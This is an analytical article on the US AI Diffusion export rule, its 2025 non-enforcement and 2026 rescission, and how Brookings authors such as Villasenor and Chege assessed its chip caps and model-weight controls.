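# How Brookings scholars assessed the Biden AI Diffusion Rule

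## What the AI Diffusion Rule required and what happened to it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that limited how many advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips most countries could receive. The Biden administration published it as the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" on January 15, 2025, five days before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three groups, capped chip exports to the middle group, and for the first time placed the most powerful AI models under export control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally did so in November 2026, having never enforced it. During 2025, several authors at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published assessments of all or part of the rule.

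### Chip controls before the rule

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US president the power to impose these controls, which he exercises mainly through the Department of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of controlled items, decides on licence applications and pursues violations. The controls still apply when an owner ships an item from one foreign country to another, and they can also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

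A licence requirement restricts exports without banning them. BIS can review applications under a presumption of approval or denial, and it can write licence exceptions, which let a class of shipments go without an application if the parties meet set conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule mostly combines these tools.

AI chips became a target of export controls because training a leading model takes thousands of them running for months. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a model's design is often public or can be reverse engineered, so a rival who has the design can do little without either the weights or the chips to train new ones.

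In October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to send advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. In October 2023, it extended the chip controls to other countries of concern and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever it operated. After that, a buyer in Saudi Arabia needed a licence, while a buyer in India or Poland did not unless it had a parent in an embargoed country.

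Those controls dealt with particular destinations, where BIS judged even small numbers of chips to be dangerous. The 2025 rule dealt with large numbers of chips going almost anywhere. BIS gave three reasons for the step:

- Every export of advanced models, or of the means to make them, raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally. BIS pointed to public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.
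- The world cannot get the full benefit of AI unless approved foreign organisations can obtain chips in quantity.
- American companies need to build some of their large data centres abroad if the United States is to keep its lead.

BIS worried about military and intelligence uses of AI, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, and help for non-experts in making chemical or biological weapons. It also wanted each new generation of models to stay in a few secure places at first, so that governments could learn what the models could do before they spread. The second and third reasons conflict with the first, and most of the rule's complexity comes from trying to satisfy all of them.

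### The three tiers and the routes to chips

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any destination, then relaxed that requirement depending on the country. Nearly everyone except BIS called the resulting country groups tiers.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in the allies' common interest. Companies based there could keep buying chips without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the tier or rent such companies enough computing power to train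 a controlled model.

The bottom tier was Macau and about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule kept the existing presumption of denial for them.

The middle tier contained all other countries, about 150 of them, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal as well as India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf states. Chips could reach these countries by four routes, each with its own cap. BIS set the caps in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, scores about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the control applied to any chip. The last column below shows the caps divided by the H100's score.

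| Route | Who shares the cap | Cap | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for small orders | One final owner | 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 a year |
| Licence within the country allocation | All licensed buyers in a country | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 |
| National Validated End User (NVEU) | One approved company in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
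| Universal Validated End User (UVEU) | One approved company from the top tier | 25% of the company's computing power across all countries outside the top tier, 7% in any one of them | Depends on the company's size |

Under the exception for small orders, exporters needed no licence, but the buyer had to certify that it was within its yearly limit and the exporter had to pass the certificate to BIS. Shipments of more than about 200 H100s required a separate notice. The chips had to go directly to their final owner, not through a distributor.

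Larger purchases needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its allocation and then refuse further applications, so the allocation was, in effect, first come, first served. A country's allocation could be doubled if its government gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, puts the doubled allocation at roughly 100,000 high-end processors. BIS measured the allocation in computing power, so a country buying newer, faster chips would use it up with fewer of them.

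A middle-tier country could have more chips than the 50,000 in its allocation, because chips that went to companies with NVEU status did not count against it. Several such companies could operate in the same country, each with its own cap. A company from any country outside the bottom tier could apply for the status if it accepted security conditions and a review by several government departments. BIS set the NVEU caps to allow clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. The schedule of caps therefore depended on a January 2025 forecast of how fast the largest clusters would grow through 2027. BIS set no figures beyond that year and planned to review the caps annually.

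UVEU status was for companies based in the top tier, in practice mainly the large American cloud providers. One approval let a company build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier, provided it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. A holder could place up to 25% of its computing power outside the top tier and 7% in any single country there, and an American holder had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore place 70,000 in one middle-tier country, more than that country's whole default allocation, while a company a tenth of that size could place only 7,000. These limits favoured the biggest firms and tied a middle-tier country's supply to how much those firms built elsewhere. John Villasenor, the Brookings author who wrote most directly about the rule, directs most of his criticism at the caps.

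### The control on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of some AI models, because a limit on chips does little if someone can copy a finished model. This requirement applied to closed models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training them had taken more than 10^26 computational operations. BIS reasoned that controlling models below that threshold would achieve nothing because they were already on servers around the world, while its technical experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities markedly easier.

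Licence applications for countries outside the top tier faced a presumption of denial. A licence exception allowed companies based in the top tier to keep controlled weights in any country outside the bottom tier if they met security requirements. An American developer could thus run its model on its own servers in Brazil, but a Brazilian company that wanted to hold the weights itself would probably have been refused a licence. Brazilian customers could still use the model over the internet, because the rule placed no new restriction on such access. The licence requirement also covered weights that foreign developers produced abroad on chips subject to US controls.

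Two exemptions narrowed the control. The first covered published weights and versions of them modified with only modest extra training. The second covered any closed model no more capable than the best published one, however much computing power had gone into it, since no one would have reason to steal it. The control would therefore have applied only to closed models more capable than the best open one.

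BIS acknowledged that computing power is a rough measure of a model's danger and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It relied on evidence that more computation goes with better performance when a model's design stays the same. But designs change, and BIS observed that developers of closed models had found ways to get more capability from the same computation. Any such advance lets a more dangerous model fall below a fixed computing threshold.

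### From announcement to formal rescission

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before its formal publication. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 15, 2026, to comply with some of the security requirements. BIS abandoned the rule before the May deadline.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a press release in two versions, on May 12 and 13, 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, compared them in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The May 12 document described the rescission as "initiated", while the May 13 web page described it as "announced". In both, BIS told exporters that it had instructed its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It called the policy behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said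 that dropping it would keep the United States at the forefront of AI innovation and preserve the country's AI dominance. BIS promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and, at some later point, a replacement.

The older controls stayed in force, which evidently confused some exporters. A year later, BIS had to issue guidance explaining that companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country still needed a licence anywhere outside the United States, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That requirement dated from 2023 and did not depend on the abandoned rule.

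Meanwhile, the text of the AI Diffusion Rule remained law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* shows that the official code still listed the 18 allies and the small-order exception in December 2025. Other think tanks suggested ideas for a replacement, and the Commerce Department sent its own draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it in March.

The rule was still in force but nobody would enforce it, which led Senator Elizabeth Warren to ask the GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it can take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to disapprove it by special procedures. If the press release was a rule, BIS had issued it without first submitting it to Congress and the GAO.

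The GAO answered on May 12, 2026, and reached a different conclusion on each half of the announcement. It held that the non-enforcement policy was a rule. The act uses the general administrative law definition of a rule as an agency statement, with future effect, that carries out or changes law or policy. The press release came from an agency, applied to every company subject to the AI Diffusion Rule, had future effect and reversed an existing policy.

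The Commerce Department objected that the announcement was a first step, not a final action. The GAO replied that the court test the department relied on determines when a private party may sue over an agency's action, not when Congress may review it. It added that the instruction was not provisional, since BIS had published no draft and asked for no comments.

The harder objection was that agencies always choose what to enforce, and the act exempts internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. The GAO looked to its earlier decisions, including one that found a Department of Education policy exempt. That policy suspended the usual penalties for missed student loan payments for twelve months, but the payments remained due and interest kept accruing. In the GAO's view, BIS had gone further by setting aside the licensing and reporting duties themselves, for everyone and with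 no end date. The Commerce Department had also weakened its own case by telling the GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal procedure.

The GAO treated the planned rescission separately from the non-enforcement policy. Rescinding a regulation requires a rulemaking procedure, and the department told the GAO on January 30, before the draft replacement went to the White House and came back, that it had not taken the necessary steps. The GAO therefore found that there was no completed rescission for Congress to review yet. For exporters, non-enforcement had much the same effect as repeal, since shipments could go ahead either way. The GAO concluded that BIS should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress first, but it did not order BIS to start enforcing the rule.

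In mid-2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that BIS planned to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of the fiscal year in September. BIS did so seven weeks late with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that removes the worldwide licence requirement and the other changes made in January 2025. BIS published the interim rule on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

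The new rule still addresses the Biden administration's concern that chips could reach China through third countries. It restores the earlier licence requirements for countries of concern and adds five more countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips for American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to data centres anywhere that rent out significant computing power to companies from China and the other embargoed countries.

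BIS states in the new rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The May 2025 announcement came before the main compliance date, so the caps never blocked an order and there is no record of their effects to study. The Brookings authors who wrote about those effects in 2025 were making predictions. Brookings states that the conclusions in each of its publications are solely those of its authors and do not reflect the views of the institution, its management or its other scholars.

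## John Villasenor's case against the limits on chip exports

John Villasenor is a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings and a professor of electrical engineering, law, public policy and management at the University of California, Los Angeles. Brookings lists integrated circuit design among his areas of expertise. In *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), which Brookings published on January 23, he sets aside the control on model weights and argues that the chip limits would weaken the lead that BIS wanted to protect. Six days later he published a shorter article about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had just unsettled the stock market.

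### The argument against the caps

Villasenor first argues that the rule would make chips scarce in middle-tier countries. A UVEU, an approved company from the top tier, could keep at most 25% of its computing power outside the top tier and 7% in any one middle-tier country. For a company with computing power equal to 1,000,000 chips, those caps would be 250,000 and 70,000. Filling its quota in three countries would use 210,000 and leave 40,000 for everywhere else outside the top tier. Villasenor expects companies to do roughly this in large markets such as India and Brazil. He thinks even those countries would often get less than they needed, and most of the others could find themselves "out in the cold".

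The arithmetic is right, but the 7% cap worked against concentration. Without it, the company could have put all 250,000 chips in India, but the cap meant it needed at least four countries to use its full allowance. Small countries would have lost out because of the 25% cap and because companies prefer big markets, as they would under any rule. The caps also applied to each company separately, so five companies of this size could have put 350,000 chips in India between them. And the caps grew with the company, so one that had reached its 25% limit could add a chip in the middle tier for every three it added in the top tier.

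Villasenor also warns of regulatory capture. He describes the rule as "a centrally planned global computing economy" in which a few privileged firms would grow close to the officials overseeing them and press for interpretations and updates that preserved their position. Newcomers would struggle to get approval however good their products were, and the shortage would raise prices, benefiting the firms already approved.

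Villasenor also complains that the criteria for approval are unclear, which is only partly right. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out nineteen numbered paragraphs of conditions, including a ban on windows in the server area. But a company seeking NVEU status, the approval for a single country, also needed an arrangement between its own government and Washington, and could lose the status if either government withdrew. Its supply of chips would therefore have depended on diplomacy as well as its own conduct. The security conditions would also have been easier for a large cloud company to afford than for a new one. Both facts are better evidence for his worry about favouritism than the vagueness he objects to.

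He also points out that advanced AI chips have uses beyond AI. They do fast arithmetic in parallel, which is useful for analysing large data sets, generating graphics and solving optimisation problems. The caps counted chips regardless of what their owners did with them, so a shortage in a middle-tier country would have affected these uses too. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security let exporters send chips not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside the bottom tier without a licence, unless the buyer belonged to a bottom-tier company. The small-order exception would also have covered many research groups.

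Villasenor's most consequential prediction is that middle-tier countries would refuse to become "computing backwaters" and would build supply chains free of American technology, which US controls could not reach. He names Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as able to pay for this, and expects excluded countries to form closer technology ties with China. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, defended the controls on China but shared some of this concern. Ball (2025) warned in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* that the rule could make Chinese hardware more appealing to countries such as Malaysia and the Emirates. Two other Washington think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gave similar warnings.

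Finally, Villasenor argues that foreign sales strengthen American industry at home. The revenue funds the next generation of chips and investment in startups, and the resulting industry attracts talented students and founders. Lower sales would slow that cycle. He therefore recommends that the Trump administration shelve the rule and take a "clean slate approach" to keeping the lead in AI while protecting national security.

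The Biden administration wanted much the same outcome. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Villasenor and the administration disagree over whether caps would keep other countries using American technology or drive them away from it.

### Whose chips the caps counted

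Villasenor mistakes the UVEU caps for a limit on sales. He writes that approved companies could ship no more than 25% of their computing power to customers in the middle tier, and that this would "dramatically shrink" the world market for American chips. But the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the percentages to chips "owned by the entity" and its parents and subsidiaries. The caps governed where a cloud company such as Microsoft could put its own chips and did not limit how many chips Nvidia could sell to other buyers.

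Nvidia had other ways to reach an Indian buyer. Villasenor describes one, selling to a company with NVEU status. He doesn't discuss the small-order exception or a licence within India's country allocation. The country allocations alone added up to about 7.5 million H100s across 150 countries. Demand is very uneven, so much of this would have gone unused. But a small country with no giant data centre under construction would probably have struggled to use up its share, so it is hard to accept that most of the middle tier would have been largely unable to get significant quantities of chips.

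Companies in the middle tier could also rent computing power elsewhere. BIS explicitly allowed approved companies to rent chips to outsiders for running models, but not for training the most advanced ones. A bank in São Paulo, for example, could have used a data centre in Virginia. Renting has drawbacks, including dependence on a foreign supplier, but it is a milder problem than having no access to computing power.

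The caps would have mattered most where someone wanted to build very large clusters. Villasenor's argument depends most on the size of that demand, which he does not estimate. Even an accurate estimate would not directly measure lost revenue. If buyers in the top tier were willing to take every chip the factories could produce, the caps would have changed where the chips went but left total sales about the same.

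Controls can cost a chipmaker money. *Ball game's over*, a later Brookings commentary, recounts how Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion after the Commerce Department in April 2025 blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that earlier rules had permitted. When the department relented in July, the Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it. This fits Villasenor's view that lost customers may not come back, but it is weak evidence about the middle tier, because China is a rival with its own plan to replace American chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that supports the controls, says Beijing has funded that plan since 2014, well before the current restrictions, and uses this to rebut the claim that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency (FDD, 2025).

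Excluded countries could not have turned quickly to China for AI chips. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller cites US testimony that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China had legally imported about a million Nvidia chips the year before. Miller found one announced deal for Huawei AI chips abroad, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. Building an independent supply chain would have been harder still, since a single Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines and sells them for over $100 million each.

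BIS had also given foreign companies a reason to avoid Chinese suppliers, because applicants for UVEU or NVEU status had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips from China. All this means that the shift Villasenor feared could hardly have happened before 2027, when the published caps ran out, but it doesn't disprove his prediction about the next decade.

A larger problem is that Villasenor's article of January 23 does not address BIS's main justification for the rule, the risk that chips and models would reach China through third countries. He lists the harms of the caps without asking how much diversion they would have prevented, or how his clean-slate policy would prevent it instead. Even if all his predictions were right, they would not show whether the rule's benefits outweighed its harms.

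### DeepSeek and the benefits of scarcity

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as the best public American model of that kind. DeepSeek said that training V3, the model R1 is built on, cost about $5.6 million, while leading American models cost tens or hundreds of millions. As Ball notes, such a figure leaves out the price of the chips, the data centre and the staff.

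In *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, published on January 29, 2025, Villasenor argues that if DeepSeek's cost claims prove accurate, the controls may be speeding up the progress they were supposed to slow. He says American engineers have so much computing power that they feel less pressure to use it efficiently. He writes that "scarcity fosters innovation," since Chinese engineers cannot simply add more of the best chips and so look for more efficient ways to train models. He considers it inevitable that China will also make leading chips of its own, and says it will then have both plentiful computing power and better methods. He recommends that the United States rely on domestic investment and light AI regulation to stay ahead.

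DeepSeek trained V3 before the AI Diffusion Rule existed, so its success is mainly evidence about the older controls on China, not the new rule's caps on the middle tier. Villasenor also cites two other weaknesses of the older controls as evidence that controls fail. Chips are sold on a black market, and Chinese companies can use computers in other countries. These weaknesses are equally good reasons for a rule covering third countries, like the one BIS had just issued.

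Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim answered the general argument on February 5, without naming Villasenor, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They make three points:

- Efficiency gains are normal. Over twelve years, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halved about every eight months, a 262,000-fold reduction in all. American companies take part in this too, and can apply DeepSeek's methods to far more chips.
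- Scarcity also limits experiments. Developers try many designs before they settle on one, and those with few chips can try fewer. If having less computing power produced better ideas overall, poorly equipped startups would lead the field.
- The controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek already owned 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the restrictions, and it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. BIS did not ban the H800 until October 2023.

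The third point weakens Villasenor's argument most, because it suggests that DeepSeek was less short of chips than he assumed. RAND rates the H800's performance as equal to that of the restricted H100. The H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China when Lin and Heim wrote, had 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named the chip embargo as the company's main constraint.

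Yet at least one control does seem to have prompted an invention. The 2022 rules limited how fast chips could communicate with one another. Newsio's *In fighting AI chip trade war with China, there's one big mistake* quotes Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics as saying that DeepSeek appeared to have used clever software and hardware engineering to neutralise that limit. So the effect Villasenor describes is real, but he does not show that it outweighs the harm from the experiments Chinese companies could not run.

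### The gap between Chinese and American models in 2026

If scarcity helped China more than it hurt, Chinese developers should have caught up or pulled ahead. Estimates of the gap in 2026 differ. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the gap was about two months. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so its estimate is more convincing.

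The size of the gap also varied by subject. On one mathematics test, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, the scores were 44% and 78%. This may help explain why Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model just 2.7% ahead in March, as Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports. A small difference in scores can hide a longer delay, especially on tests where every good model gets close to full marks.

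The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a gap of four to fourteen months. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, DW (2026) put the gap at just a few months. The controls did not keep China far behind, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reasonably concludes that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Establishing Villasenor's stronger claim, that the controls accelerate this development, would require knowing how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been free to buy any chip.

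His point about efficiency has better support. CAISI found that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. But these figures are based on the prices the developers charge, and a low price can reflect thin profits as well as efficient engineering.

Some of China's progress may come more from copying than from invention. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, takes much less computing power than reaching the same ability independently. Ball suspected distillation from the start because V3 often identified itself as an OpenAI model. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found increasingly sophisticated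 uses of American models' output. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. Prominent US developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026).

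The more of China's progress distillation explains, the less is due to methods that Chinese engineers invented under pressure, which weakens part of Villasenor's case. But distillation also gives China a way around the chip controls, as Reuters observes, and so supports his broader doubt that limiting hardware can preserve an American lead.

Ball argues that the economic and military value of AI comes from running models for millions of people, which takes far more chips than matching a benchmark once, so model quality may be the wrong measure. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after R1 came out, and Miller presumes it lacked the chips to meet demand. Miller also cites reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, so poor management could be as much to blame for the shortage as the controls.

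### Donors and press coverage

The January 29 article includes a disclosure that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are "general, unrestricted donors" to Brookings, and a statement that no donation influenced its findings. All four companies buy advanced AI chips in bulk, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft run cloud businesses of the kind that would have sought UVEU status. The rule's caps would have restricted their building abroad, but its approval system would have protected them from smaller competitors. Villasenor attacks both features, most harshly the privileges that such companies stood to gain, so the donations do not obviously explain his views.

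Journalists quickly picked up Villasenor's criticism. A February 2025 story carried by Newsio quotes his remark that limiting fast multiplication in 150 countries would come to look "quixotic". It names him but attributes his predictions to "Brookings", which takes no institutional position. The story is also mostly about DeepSeek and China, so readers could easily mistake his warnings about the middle tier for a judgment of the China controls.

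The libertarian magazine Reason used the same article to criticise President Trump for letting the rule go ahead. *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*, written before the May compliance deadline, uses Villasenor's phrase "byzantine and problematic set of limits". It also cites him for the claim that the limits reduce demand for American chips, but he had predicted that they would, and exporters did not yet have to comply with them.

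## Other Brookings publications: African access to AI models and a briefing for congressional staff

Villasenor left the control on model weights aside, but Grace Chege discussed it in *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, an essay Brookings published on February 21, 2025. Chege was a junior research scholar at the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa, and not a Brookings scholar. Her essay was part of a Brookings series in which six contributors wrote about AI safety from Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, Oceania and the Caribbean (Okolo, 2025, *A new writing series*). Only three paragraphs of the essay concern the AI Diffusion Rule.

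### What African researchers stood to lose

Chege asks whether African safety researchers can build their work on "open-access AI". She uses the term for models ranging from those with published weights to those available only through a cloud service or an API, which lets programs send requests to a model on its developer's servers. Outsiders with such access can test a model for dangerous behaviour, and those who have the weights can also retrain it to be safer.

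Her main worry is that researchers depend on model developers, who alone decide what to share and with whom. Her ILINA colleague Sienka Dounia told her that his requests for access met with scepticism. OpenAI and the French company Mistral have become less open. Chege expects governments to add their own restrictions as AI becomes more important to national security, and she cites the AI Diffusion Rule as evidence that this has begun.

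Chege notes that the rule required a licence to export the weights of the largest models and exempted 18 allies, none of them African. (The essay misprints the threshold of 10^26 operations as "1,026 FLOPs".) She thinks African governments might struggle to meet the licence conditions because they are poorly equipped to guard against the chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that worried BIS. The rule also favoured partners whose supply chains did not depend on China, but China is the leading exporter of AI technology to Africa. In 2023 Huawei announced plans to invest $430 million in AI infrastructure there over five years. She concludes that African researchers could lose access to future American models.

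Part of this argument conflates the chip rules with the weight rules. The condition about Chinese suppliers applied to companies seeking UVEU or NVEU status to buy chips in bulk. It could have hurt an African cloud company that used a lot of Huawei hardware, but it did not determine who could receive weights. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to weight exports to any country outside the top tier, however well its government policed dangerous uses. An African institute that wanted its own copy of a controlled model would therefore have been less likely to get it than Chege suggests.

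Very few researchers would have been in that position, though. The rule did not restrict published weights or the use of models over the internet, which together make up most of what Chege calls open access. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason before the rule's compliance date that every existing model was below the threshold. Even above the threshold, the control applied only to closed models more capable than the best open one. If Chinese open models trail the American leaders by eight months or less, as the 2026 estimates suggest, the control would cover only the newest closed models.

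The remaining case is a developer willing to give an African laboratory the weights of its best secret model. Companies guard those weights for commercial reasons and would seldom share them under any rule. Chege complains about both developers' discretion and BIS, but developers' discretion is therefore the larger obstacle. She concedes that the controls applied only to advanced models, and treats them mainly as a sign of a "tightening grip".

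Government safety institutes, which test leading models and sometimes get access before release, offer another route to model access. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* reports that very few countries in the Global South take part in their networks. Kenya has joined the international network. Chege also recommends that African researchers specialise in tests that developers need but neglect, such as those in languages other than English, and trade that expertise for access. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed this exchange as long as the testers worked over the internet.

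The rule might also have changed which models developing countries chose. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that a middle-tier developer who trained an advanced model on American chips could avoid the weight control by publishing the weights. CSIS saw this as an incentive to move towards open models, with China presenting itself as their patron through companies such as DeepSeek. The incentive to publish would have meant little to African developers in the near term, since few could pay for a training run above the threshold. Chege cites an estimate that the largest runs could cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

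Using someone else's open model is much cheaper. Chege reports that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled leading closed models at about 3% of their running costs. African researchers who were denied an American model's weights could have downloaded R1 and kept working, so the denial might have hurt American influence more than African research.

### Who could afford the chips

Chege argues that most African developers lack a computer suitable for running even a free model. She cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African data science platform. Only 1% had a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, on their own premises. Another 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud, and most of them could afford no more than about $1,000 a month, which Chege equates to two hours a day on an old Nvidia A100. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free cloud tools with awkward limits. She also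 says that an A100 cost 22% of annual economic output per person in South Africa, 69% in Senegal and 75% in Kenya.

Some of these figures look wrong. A budget of $1,000 for sixty hours is almost $17 an hour, several times the usual cloud price of a single A100. Kenya's annual output per person is roughly $2,000, and 75% of that is $1,500, far less than an A100 normally costs. So Chege probably overstates the price of renting a chip and understates the price of buying one. Neither calculation affects the finding that 95% had no dependable access.

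The AI Diffusion Rule would have done little to worsen this shortage. Its small-order exception let each buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and a developer who cannot afford one A100 would not reach that limit. Even the shared computing facilities that some researchers want the African Union to set up could have bought their first chips under the exception. Access to reliable electricity was a more immediate problem. Chege reports that only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and that countries there average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America.

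The shortage also outlasted the rule. In June 2026, more than a year after BIS announced that it would not enforce the caps, Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* put Africa and Latin America's combined share of the world's AI computing capacity at 3%. Removing the caps wasn't enough to bring chips to countries that lacked the money and electricity for them.

Larger government projects came up at a webinar for the series' contributors two days before Chege's essay appeared. In the transcript, Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies calls for "digital compute security". He compares it to energy security, saying a country should have enough computing power that it does not depend entirely on others.

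Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another outside contributor, doubted that every country should build its own data centres, because they take years to finish and their chips may be outdated by then. He also wondered whether many countries could get the chips, or a better place on the "tier list", and gave the AI Diffusion Rule as one reason. Ramlal replied that most governments would not let another country process sensitive national data. Kraprayoon then suggested that poorer countries could seek guaranteed access to computers abroad, with technical safeguards for sensitive work.

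How much the rule would have harmed the Global South depends largely on who is right about this. The rule still let middle-tier countries rent computing power to run models. Renting is often enough for a hospital or a start-up, but it may not be for a government that wants to keep its records and most important services under its own control. Even a guarantee of access depends on the country that gives it keeping its promise.

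### The briefing for congressional staff

On June 24, 2025, six weeks after the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, Brookings held an online session on AI diffusion for congressional staff. It was the 42nd meeting of the Congressional Study Group on Foreign Relations and National Security. All four speakers were outside experts:

- Aaron Cooper, a partner at the law firm Jenner & Block and until recently a deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House.
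- Janet Egan, who had worked for the Australian government before becoming a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.
- Kevin Frazier, a senior editor at *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, who also held a fellowship in AI and law at the University of Texas.
- Nikita Lalwani, an attorney at Jenner & Block and until recently the National Security Council's director for technology and national security.

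The Brookings summary mostly reports the panel's views without saying who held them. It gives no verdict on the caps or the tiers, and it describes the rule as rescinded, though the administration had so far only announced that it would rescind it. The recommended reading included proposals Egan wrote for CNAS, which are more specific.

According to the summary, the panel considered chips the easiest part of AI to control, because they are physical, proprietary goods in which the United States has a clear lead. Open models, algorithms, data and APIs cross borders much more freely. This supports BIS's decision to build the rule mainly around chips and exempt published weights. It also suggests that licence requirements aimed at data centres with Chinese customers will be hard to enforce, since inspecting a shipment is easier than finding out who is using a computer remotely.

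Chips are easy to control only by comparison, however, and the panel said that BIS lacked the resources to keep up with AI and that Congress should provide them. This is a practical objection to the AI Diffusion Rule that Villasenor did not make. Keeping track of the rule's allocations, certificates and company approvals would have taken many people, and an agency short of staff might have processed applications slowly or checked them poorly. Slow processing would have made honest buyers wait longer than intended, and poor checks would have made the rule easier for smugglers to evade. The summary gives no staffing or budget figures, so readers can't judge from it how serious the problem would have been.

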